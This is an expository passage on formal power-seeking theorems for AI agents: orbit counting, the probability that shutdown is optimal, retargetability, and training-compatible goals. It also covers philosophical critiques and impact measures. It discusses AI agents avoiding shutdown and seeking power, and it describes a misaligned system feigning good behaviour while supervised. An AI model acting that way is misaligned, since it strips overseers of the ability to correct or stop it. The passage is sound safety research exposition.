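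"Most" is therefore much weaker here than "nearly all", and it allows a tie. With independent uniform rewards and a very patient agent, going right is optimal for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and entering the dead end for 24%. Going right is the most common optimal choice in this graph, but it is suboptimal for slightly more than half of reward functions.

Counting each permutation equally is also an assumption. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, since designers usually try to write a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a member that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't show how hard this is, because they count reward functions without modelling how people choose them.

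### Why keeping options open wins the vote

Proposition 6.9 gives conditions under which keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate. The main condition is that the agent's options after one action include an exact copy of its options after the other. In the example, the left junction pairs with the right junction, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2. Every route on the left then has a matching route on the right, but some routes on the right have no match on the left, because the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

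The result about optimality also requires that the agent can reach the left and right states only through these two actions. The result about POWER also requires that the agent cannot return to the start after going left. The example meets both conditions.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function R makes going left better than going right. Let R′ be the reward function that swaps the reward of each left state with that of its partner on the right. The best values of the two directions then satisfy

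right under R′ ≥ left under R > right under R ≥ left under R′.

The first inequality holds because, under R′, the right side has the left side's old rewards and a copy of every left route. The last inequality holds because the left side has the right side's old rewards but lacks some of the right side's routes. Going right is therefore better than going left under R′. The dead end keeps its reward, so if going left was better than the dead end under R, going right is better than the dead end under R′.

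Swapping a second time restores R, so different reward functions always have different partners. Each reward function that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so functions favoring left can't outnumber those favoring right in any orbit. Functions favoring right can outnumber those favoring left because some of them have no partner that favors left. For example, if the reward is 1 at both L2 and R2, the swap changes nothing, and right is better because the agent can collect the reward at R2 on every step but the reward at L2 only on every other step.

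Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately reduces what the agent can do later, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the optimal policy broke the vase, because that robot had one particular reward function and breaking the vase saved it two steps. When breaking something opens a faster route, the routes that leave it intact no longer contain an exact copy of the routes that break it, so the proposition doesn't apply. The incentive to keep options open can therefore protect a vase, but not reliably when the vase blocks a faster route.

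This connection with side effects was the original reason for the work. Turner told the podcast AXRP that he wanted to understand why attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals, worked even with randomly generated goals. As an everyday example of the proposition, he described someone who, before going shopping, can ring a friend either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you". After the insult, the person can still do almost everything else, but has lost the options that depended on the friend's help.

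Turner called the need for an exact copy "pretty delicate". A single route that takes one step longer on the larger side can break the match, even if that side offers far more choice overall. He suspected that nearly exact copies would support slightly weaker conclusions, but the proposition covers only exact ones.

### Average reward and long-run behaviour

Matching is easier if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an infinite future. Only its long-run behaviour then matters, because rewards during any finite stretch don't change the average. Turner and colleagues represent this behaviour by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, which they call a recurrent state distribution. Staying in R1 gives one such distribution, and spending equal time in L1 and L2 gives another.

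Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these distributions. If one set contains a copy of the other, the agent tends to end up in the larger set, in the same voting sense as before. The theorem requires that neither set share states with any other long-run behaviour that could be uniquely best. The routes to the two sets can differ in length and complexity.

For example, suppose a robot can work in any of three rooms, and each position in one room corresponds to a position in the others, so the long-run behaviours available in each room are copies of those in the others. If one door locks the robot into a single room and another gives it access to the other two, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour the second door, however far away the two rooms are.

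The theorem predicts where agents tend to end up, but it predicts their next action only if their choices lead to separate sets of outcomes. Turner and colleagues think this condition is reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a case where it fails. Someone who has to travel to a random place on Earth should usually begin by driving to the nearest airport, because most places are out of driving range. But someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere from where it stands can reach most destinations without going to the airport, so driving there is no longer generally useful.

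Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting state, comparing staying there forever with all the other available long-run behaviours. Average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere else, and do so strictly more often in some orbits if there are at least two other resting states. The proof again swaps rewards, pairing each reward function that makes the chosen state best with one that makes another resting state best.

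The corollary doesn't imply that an agent avoids passing through the state. A robot can stand still in the centre of a room, so the centre counts as a resting state, but the robot can cross it on the way to somewhere better.

### Shutdown as one outcome among many

Unlike the centre of the room, shutdown is a state the robot can't leave. If an MDP represents shutdown as a terminal state, an agent can end up elsewhere only by never entering that state. Corollary 6.14 therefore implies that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown whenever the agent can reach other resting states.

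Stronger assumptions give the exact probability that shutdown is optimal. Suppose the agent can reach shutdown and n other resting states, and the rewards of all these states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(n + 1). With 9 alternatives, shutdown is optimal for 10% of reward functions, and avoiding it is optimal for the other 90%. With 999 alternatives, shutdown is optimal for one reward function in a thousand. These figures are the same for any continuous distribution.

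The calculation treats the reward for being off as being as random as any other, but a designer is unlikely to choose it that way. A reward function that rewards only delivered parcels would never make shutdown optimal, since a machine that is off delivers nothing. If a designer gives the shutdown state the highest reward, shutdown is optimal however many alternatives there are. The 10% is a share of possible reward functions under a neutral assumption, not the probability that a particular robot will accept being turned off.

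Under average reward, the effort needed to avoid shutdown also doesn't matter. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post on the same theory, says that if the agent will be shut down unless it acts, the share of far-sighted agents that should act is the same however complex the preventive action is. This is the limiting case of the robot with the off switch, which gained by disabling the switch whenever the chance of shutdown exceeded 1 − γ, a threshold that falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

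Discounting can greatly change the result. Suppose the agent has nine alternatives to shutdown, but reaching any of them takes k extra steps that earn nothing. If the rewards in the ten resting states are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal with probability 1 − 0.9γᵏ. For k = 10, this is about 19% at γ = 0.99 and 69% at γ = 0.9. An agent with a moderate discount rate will therefore accept shutdown under most reward functions if avoiding it takes many steps.

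Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as the discount rate γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly gains POWER for a given distribution at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the connection between average optimality and optimality at discount rates slightly below 1 to future work.

### Games, end screens and the definition of a state

The same counting works in games. The informal guide considers Tic-Tac-Toe against an opponent with a fixed strategy, with random rewards for the possible final boards instead of a reward for winning. At one point, the player has five moves that end the game immediately and one that keeps five further endings available. For a very patient player with rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, the move that continues the game is optimal with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 10%, even though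 the reward distribution doesn't favor longer games.

In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, going left takes the player into a ghost, while other directions keep thousands of long-run behaviours available. They keep the game's rules but remove its score, and they represent death by a final screen that shows the board at the moment of death. Most reward functions then make avoiding the ghost average-optimal, even though most of them don't resemble the usual score. On AXRP, Turner explained that swapping rewards turns a reward function that favours dying to the nearby ghost into one that favours dying on level 53, which requires the agent to survive until then.

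The host, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if every death led to the same screen showing only the words "game over". Turner replied that average-optimal policies would then have no general tendency to stay alive. If all routes lead to one final state, an agent that considers only the infinite future is indifferent between dying now and dying later. The informal guide reaches a different conclusion for a generic screen, because it counts thousands of cycles that the player can repeat forever without dying. The two answers are compatible if the result depends on whether the player can survive indefinitely. A detail in the design of the last screen can create or remove a general incentive to survive, which no one would expect of a human player.

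Filan objected that such far-sighted agents are a poor model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed and suggested using a discount rate slightly below 1, so that rewards collected before the final screen still count. But this requires checking whether the stricter matching conditions hold.

The theorems depend as much on how reward is defined as on how states are defined. Turner said on AXRP that if a utility function can depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations, then there is no instrumental convergence in deterministic environments. Every first action leads to equally many possible histories, so for every goal that favours going left, another favours going right. Instrumental convergence is strong, however, if the utility function depends only on what the agent observes. The theorems therefore concern goals about the state of the world, such as having a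 box in a certain place, and not every possible goal.

### When gaining POWER is a detour

More POWER doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. On AXRP, Turner described someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Spending an extra step to upgrade the teleporter would add the missing place, which would increase the person's power. But for most destinations the upgrade wastes time, and the optimal policy is to teleport immediately.

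In a small graph from Turner and colleagues, going north lets the agent reach three outcomes, while going north-east lets it reach only two of them. For a very patient agent with uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the north-east. Yet going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because the detour is worthwhile only if the additional outcome is the best of the three. The measures disagree because POWER averages how much reward an agent can get, whereas the probability of being optimal counts each reward function once, regardless of how much more reward the better direction gives.

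This environment doesn't violate Theorem 6.13, since the outcomes behind the two actions overlap and the choice is not a fork of the kind described above. But it does refute the simpler claim that optimal policies always gain as much power as they can. Even where gaining POWER is optimal at one step, the agent may give it up at the next, because an agent that kept all its options open forever would never collect the reward in its best resting state.

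The tendency should be stronger if the larger set of outcomes contains several separate copies of the smaller one. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* argues that two copies make the larger set at least twice as likely to be optimal. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the analysis to decision-making procedures that are not optimal, and as part of this reports lower bounds on the tendency that rise with the amount of power at stake.

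All the main results assume a finite MDP in which the agent sees the full state. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and Turner and colleagues add that irregular randomness can destroy the symmetries that the proofs need. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In a May 2023 note, Turner called the informal guide correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how relevant such theorems are to existential risk.

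### Power over other agents

The theorems don't show that an agent will take control away from people, which is the fear behind the off-switch example, because an MDP contains only one agent. Any people in it are part of the environment, like the Tic-Tac-Toe opponent whose replies follow a fixed rule. Avoiding a shutdown state amounts to resisting people only if the designer has modelled the person at the switch as part of the environment, and even then the model doesn't measure what that person loses.

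Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They cite experiments by other researchers in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became adversarial, while agents that maximised human empowerment were helpful. Those experiments show that disempowering someone is harmful when it is the agent's objective, but not that an unrelated objective leads to it.

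On AXRP, Turner described a preliminary result from work with Jacob Stavrianos. They studied games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, and extended the definition of power to what each player could achieve against the others' current strategies. The players' total power is at least that constant, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, two bad chess players can both have the power to win with certainty, because each could beat the other's current strategy. As they improve, this surplus disappears, and any further gain for one is a loss for the other.

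In few real situations is the total amount of power constant. Filan gave the example of someone who invents the computer and sells it to others, which increases everyone's ability to achieve their goals. Turner said he had no formal answer for such cases. He expected that people already compete hard for power because it is useful for so many goals. He therefore thought most straightforward ways for an AI system to gain power would involve taking it from someone.

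## Whether the power-seeking theorems apply to trained agents

Turner and colleagues' theorems count reward functions, so on their own they don't predict what a particular system will do. Such a prediction needs three more premises: that the system's goal resembles a random draw from the reward functions counted, that training produces an agent that pursues this goal fairly well, and that the resulting behaviour is serious enough to endanger people. Critics have disputed all three, and Turner himself came to doubt part of the argument.

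### Designers do not draw rewards at random

The theorems treat all permutations of a reward function alike. Turner and colleagues concede that designers may not, but reply that a harmless permutation may still be hard to find. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that this reply needs a separate argument, which the theorems don't supply. Because the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, they show at most that designers should use some judgment.

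*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates the point with an agent on Turner and colleagues' eight-state graph. If the agent values the dead end, which represents shutdown, at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it will shut itself down. Most permutations of these values would lead it elsewhere, but the agent acts on the values it has. The other permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

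Thorstad compares the agent to himself when he meets an old woman and can either help her across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, and he would rob her if those values were swapped. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the share of permutations of his values that favour a crime would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. The 1/(n + 1) probability of shutdown comes from counting permutations in the same way.

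The objection shows that the count can't predict what a particular robot will do, but it doesn't show that the robot is less likely to avoid shutdown than the count suggests. Thorstad's values formed in a society that disapproves of robbery, whereas a designer who rewards only delivered parcels has given shutdown no value at all. A simple reward written by a person can therefore make a robot more likely to avoid shutdown than a randomly drawn reward would.

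Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last once designers knew about it. They could replace the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. With 97 dream states and independent uniform rewards, for example, a very patient agent would enter Dreamland under about 97% of reward functions.

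If defenders of the theorems accept this, designers have an easy fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all alike and value them equally, they give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. For simple rewards, valuing the dream states equally is surely right. A robot rewarded for parcels earns nothing from any number of sheep, so it would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because neither offers parcels. The Dreamland example therefore shows that the number of available states proves little by itself, but it doesn't undermine Omohundro and Bostrom's older argument that a particular goal gives an agent a reason to keep running.

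It is still unclear how hard it is to find a harmless goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Thorstad challenges, Joseph Carlsmith grants that it may not be very hard to train AI systems out of unintended power-seeking if developers make an active effort, which was absent from human evolution. He still expects the incentive to seek power to arise by default in systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives.

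### Retargetability instead of optimality

The original theorems concern optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli drop the optimality requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that turns a parameter, such as a reward function, into a probability for each outcome. Their results depend on whether changing the parameter can redirect the procedure from one set of outcomes to another, a property they call retargetability.

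Their example is a Pac-Man game with three possible endings: the player is killed by a nearby ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. An agent that maximises utility dies under the two assignments that give death the highest utility and survives under the other four. Each assignment that favours death can be turned into two that favour survival, one by swapping the utilities of death and the cherry, the other by swapping those of death and the apple.

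Now suppose the agent picks its favourite ending only 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. When death is its favourite, it survives 30% of the time. After either swap, it survives 85% of the time. Survival is still the likelier result under four of the six assignments, although this agent is far from optimal. Its average chance of survival over all six is 2/3, the same as for the perfect maximiser and for an agent that picks endings at random. The tendency to survive comes from the symmetry between the endings and doesn't depend on the agent's skill.

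In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if each permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A, and no two permutations ever turn parameters that favour A into the same parameter. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for such a procedure, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. A procedure that always picks death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

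Retargetability also applies to learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A simple learner tries moves, estimates the reward of each and settles on the best. If the parameter sets the reward for each move, four permutations of it can retarget this learner from the ladder to other moves, so at least four times as many parameters lead it to another move as lead it down the ladder.

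But the result in this example depends on the choice of parameter. Suppose climbing down the ladder is the only way to survive. If the parameter assigns rewards to first moves, the player dies under most settings, because four of the five moves are fatal. If it assigns rewards to the screen the player sees 1,000 steps later, most settings favour survival, because a living player can reach many more screens. The theorem applies in both cases but gives opposite results. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying but also less useful, since people want systems they can direct towards different results.

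Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. The 2015 algorithm DQN can't learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever rewards it gets for collecting items. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it trains a policy that stays in the first room and takes the key there, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword. Swapping the two rewards would then produce a policy that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will, for most settings of the reward function, train agents that seek power. They say the agents of 2022 posed no such danger because those agents couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions involved.

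The result applies even if trained agents aren't optimal, at least where the training process is retargetable over outcomes. But "most settings" still counts every permutation of the parameters once, so the problem of how to weight them remains. For a real training process, someone also has to show that permuting the reward would redirect the agent. Turner and Tadepalli show this for small procedures and argue it semi-formally for a video game.

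### Turner's later doubts

A trained agent may not be pursuing its reward at all. Training uses rewards to adjust a network's parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that this doesn't ensure the network will keep optimising reward in situations unlike those it trained on.

Turner made strong claims for the theorems in his May 2022 dissertation. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also used instrumental convergence to answer the suggestion that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. A year later, he called his own informal guide to the theorems practically irrelevant to alignment.

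Before this change, a critic had told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation, so the critic thought it was more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner replied that an optimal agent was a useful simplification, and that researchers could work from it towards realistic agents. He later wrote that the critic was right, and that not listening was a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems offer some insight into goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan, but not into optimal policies for a reward function.

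Designers write down a reward function and can inspect it, but nobody directly specifies a network's internal goal, and the network may not acquire one. The theorems can still apply to a trained system if it has such a goal and plans competently towards it, but the relevant count is then over the goals that training could produce rather than over reward functions.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

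Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, attempt that count. They accept that training shapes goals, so the learned goal isn't a random draw from all possible reward functions. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in every state it visited during training. These reward functions all favour the same behaviour in those states but can differ on everything else.

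In the game CoinRun, an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. This training was compatible with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When testers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal even though the feedback during training was correct.

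Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state, where one action leads to permanent shutdown. They assume that neither this state nor shutdown occurred in training, and that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. Permuting the rewards of the unvisited states therefore doesn't affect the agent's behavior in training, so the permuted goals are all still compatible with that behavior.

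The rest of the proof uses retargetability. If a compatible goal makes shutdown optimal, we can swap the shutdown reward with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly, so after the swap it does better by staying on. This works if the expected discounted number of visits to that state is more than 1. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown.

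The condition on visits is easy to meet. If the agent can reach a state in one step and stay there, the discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. If getting there takes k extra steps, the number is γᵏ/(1 − γ), which stays above 1 for up to 21 extra steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 458 at γ = 0.99. With nine such states, shutdown is therefore optimal for at most 10% of compatible goals, even if all nine are ten extra steps away and γ is 0.9. In the earlier calculation with the same numbers, shutdown was optimal for 69% of reward functions, mainly because the agent kept receiving the shutdown state's reward forever.

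The result also requires that no reward is negative. If the agent received a reward of -1 at every step and shutdown ended these penalties, it would choose shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list nonnegative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, along with a high discount factor and finitely many states and actions. They call for research on how likely the assumptions are to hold.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions that the agent learns a goal during training and that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. The second assumption again weights reward functions equally, though only those within the compatible set. CoinRun is good evidence that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but it also suggests that this equal weighting is unrealistic. Most compatible reward functions assign arbitrary rewards to the unseen levels, yet the agent didn't behave arbitrarily in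 them. It kept running to the end, which had worked in training.

Developers can also shrink the compatible set by including shutdown in training. The theorem then no longer applies as it stands, because the reward for shutdown is no longer free to vary. Thorstad makes a related argument that goal misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations. He cites an agent that was meant to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys for their own sake. He also argues that no known example involves an error nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe, and that many examples depend on very simple systems. His argument about training is plausible for mistakes like the one with keys, but no amount of training covers every situation, and situations in which a system could gain a great deal of control are among the hardest to reproduce in training.

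*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would favour the dangerous goals. A highly capable system with a broad, misaligned goal would behave well as long as it expected human supervisors to penalise it for doing otherwise. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goal behind it. Once the system detected that training was over, it would seek power more openly. If this is right, treating the trained goal as a random draw from the compatible set is too optimistic. But the argument assumes the system already has such a goal and understands its own situation, so it explains how the goal could survive training better than where it comes from.

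### How much power an agent would have to want

Suppose a trained agent does tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that this is still a long way from a threat to humanity, and he separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
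- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true when Goal Pursuit is false. Many people who pursue money wouldn't want to rule the world, so Goal Pursuit can be true when Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false.

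Thorstad says that the theorems are about resistance to shutdown, which doesn't show that a system would try to disempower people. Resistance to shutdown matters to the case for catastrophe mainly because it answers the objection that people could switch off a system that did try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. Their formal measure of power doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures an agent's ability to achieve its goals, and an agent can improve that ability even when its goals are to drink green tea or save the whales.

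This objection shows that catastrophe doesn't follow from the theorems, though Turner and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that it does. It doesn't address the smaller worry that a system might resist correction, which would be a problem for its operators even if the system never tried to rule anyone.

The bank example is also less reassuring for simple reward functions, because a reward function with one term has nothing like the scruples that compete with Thorstad's interest in money. He suggests that a dangerous degree of misalignment might consist in "catastrophic underweighting", where an agent gives human disempowerment much less negative weight than it should. A reward that counts only parcels gives disempowerment zero weight. Thorstad accepts that rewards could be dramatically wrong if people had to write them as simple formal instructions, but he replies that future systems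 may not receive their goals that way, since language models already show considerable moral understanding.

To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Stuart Russell had described such a system giving tumours to every living person to run its trials faster. GPT-4o rejected the idea because its purpose would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. The answer shows that the model can recognise an instruction's unstated limits, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent, because GPT-4o had no task to complete and no means of acting.

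Turner's dissertation gives the standard reply that an AI may know what people wanted and still not do it. He uses Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing resources to prove a mathematical conjecture. It could correctly predict that people would object, but their objections aren't part of the quantity it maximises. Thorstad agrees that understanding differs from motivation, but insists that anyone who expects a system to understand what people want without being motivated to do it has to argue for it. This is fair, so the dispute depends on what training instils, and neither the theorems nor Minsky's example can settle that.

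Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the risk from AI seriously but accept part of Thorstad's point. They grant that AI systems might want power but not enough to seek human extinction, just as a state that seeks power may spare some competitors because it places at least a modest value on their people.

### When power predicts choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to save what is right in the convergence claim without relying on MDPs or discounted rewards. His agent has a random utility function, moves through a finite decision tree and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. Tarsney assumes that permuting the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities of the utility functions, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others.

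In this model, an agent's power in a position depends on the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the position makes available. A power relation between positions is weakly convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Tarsney proves that the strength of convergence depends on how one compares the sets of lotteries.

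| Position A is more powerful than B if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | strict |
| all of B's lotteries lie strictly inside the set A offers | absolute |
| A offers a relabelled copy of every lottery that B does, and others | weak |
| relabelled copies of all B's lotteries lie strictly inside the set A offers | strict |

To see what absolute convergence means, suppose an agent values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. In position B, each has a probability of 1/3, so the agent expects 0.5. In position A, it can give any one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, so it expects 0.7 if it picks the best one. B's lottery lies strictly inside the set of lotteries available at A, so any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will prefer A to B. This agent would accept up to about a 28% risk of the worst outcome to be at A instead of B.

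Such clear comparisons are rare, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that considers one outcome terrible (worth 0) and the rest fine (worth 1) prefers the first position, where it expects 1 rather than about 0.92. An agent that considers one outcome wonderful (worth 1) and the rest worthless (worth 0) prefers the second, where it expects 0.25 rather than about 0.11. The position a random agent would probably choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

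The prediction becomes much stronger if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position can offer an expected-utility maximiser more. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most such agents would be tempted by it unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a great deal by trying. Where many powerful parties hold each other in check, as people do now, pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may then be of little help in predicting what agents will do.

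This partly answers Thorstad's complaint about the size of the conclusion. An agent doesn't need an unusually strong desire for power to seek an extreme amount of it, if it can get that amount without giving up much. But Tarsney doesn't argue that future systems will be in that position. He also stresses that he hasn't shown that their goals will be even roughly random, and that an agent with good values might do no harm with the power it acquired.

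### Random desires without a drive for resources

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the premise that critics find hardest to accept. He supposes that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. He mainly disputes the inference from "this would be useful to have" to "it would be rational to pursue this". Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time and would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

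Gallow proves that when Sia makes a single decision between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. He assumes that the values she assigns to different possible worlds are independent, and that each is distributed symmetrically around the same mean. The result holds even if one of the acts gains resources or protects her life.

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from and her desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act that leads to one certain world varies as much as her desires do. The value of an act that could lead to any of four equally likely worlds is the average of four independent desires, so it varies only half as much, and the act is less often the best or worst option. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias doesn't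 clearly favour survival, because if Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, ending her life may leave less to chance than protecting it.

In decisions with several stages, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping the agent's present desires and one towards acts that give the agent more choices later. The second overlaps with Turner and colleagues' result that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Gallow denies that the second bias amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power in general, because these don't always bring more choices. Citing Gallow, Thorstad says that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with.

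Other philosophers doubt some claims that Gallow accepts. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. It considers two accounts and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence.

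Gallow and Tarsney differ largely because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney argues for survival by assuming, as an idealisation, that an agent that stays on could get whatever would have followed its shutdown by doing nothing. Survival then offers every lottery that shutdown does, and usually more. Gallow thinks that in real decisions the description of an outcome should include the choice that led to it. Being switched off and sitting idle are then different outcomes, and Sia might prefer either. Neither option offers the other's lotteries.

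Gallow is right that nobody should rule out such preferences in an agent whose desires are unknown, but we know what a simple reward function rewards. If it counts only delivered parcels, a robot gets the same reward for being off as for sitting idle, and staying on can only add to the reward it could get. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for an agent that really does maximise a simple reward, but Turner came to doubt whether training produces such agents.

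## How impact measures are defined

If an agent maximises a simple reward, the designer can use an impact measure to improve that reward without listing everything it leaves out. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat everything else. The task part is easier to write because designers are building the agent for that task. The other part is more prone to error because it has to cover anything that could go wrong, and an impact measure serves as a rough substitute for it.

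### Task reward minus a weighted penalty

Most impact measures have the same form:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is a state for comparison, such as the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d scores how far the current state is from the baseline, and the weight λ sets how much that distance matters relative to the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that such a baseline is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard for judging performance. V₀ in Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem is a standard of that kind.

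With a suitable weight λ, an agent spares the vase and still makes the omelette. Suppose that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each score 0.4 on d, and that each penalty applies once. In the vase example, the detour is better if the penalty exceeds about 0.154, so λ must be above about 0.38. If the omelette earns a reward of 1 at the moment the eggs break, making it is worthwhile if λ is below 2.5. Any weight between about 0.38 and 2.5 therefore works in both cases.

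A designer can also rank the two aims instead of weighting them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first but lets the agent give up to a fixed amount of task performance, called slack, to reduce side effects. In the vase example, a slack of 0.125, or 19% of the short path's value, is enough to let the agent take the detour.

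### An early proposal

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed an early version of this idea. They considered a very powerful AI with a goal such as making paperclips or filtering spam. Its designers could add a clause against killing people, then another against imprisoning them, and so on as the AI's influence grew. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to replace these clauses with a general notion of low impact, so that the AI would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

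In one proposal, the AI's utility is U = u − μR, where u is the utility from its task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight on that penalty. The task utility u is given an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise, the AI might accept a large penalty in exchange for an even larger gain on its task.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. In its thought experiment, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives the baseline a definite probability. The AI's impact is then the difference between the futures we would expect if the signal gets through (X) and if it doesn't (¬X).

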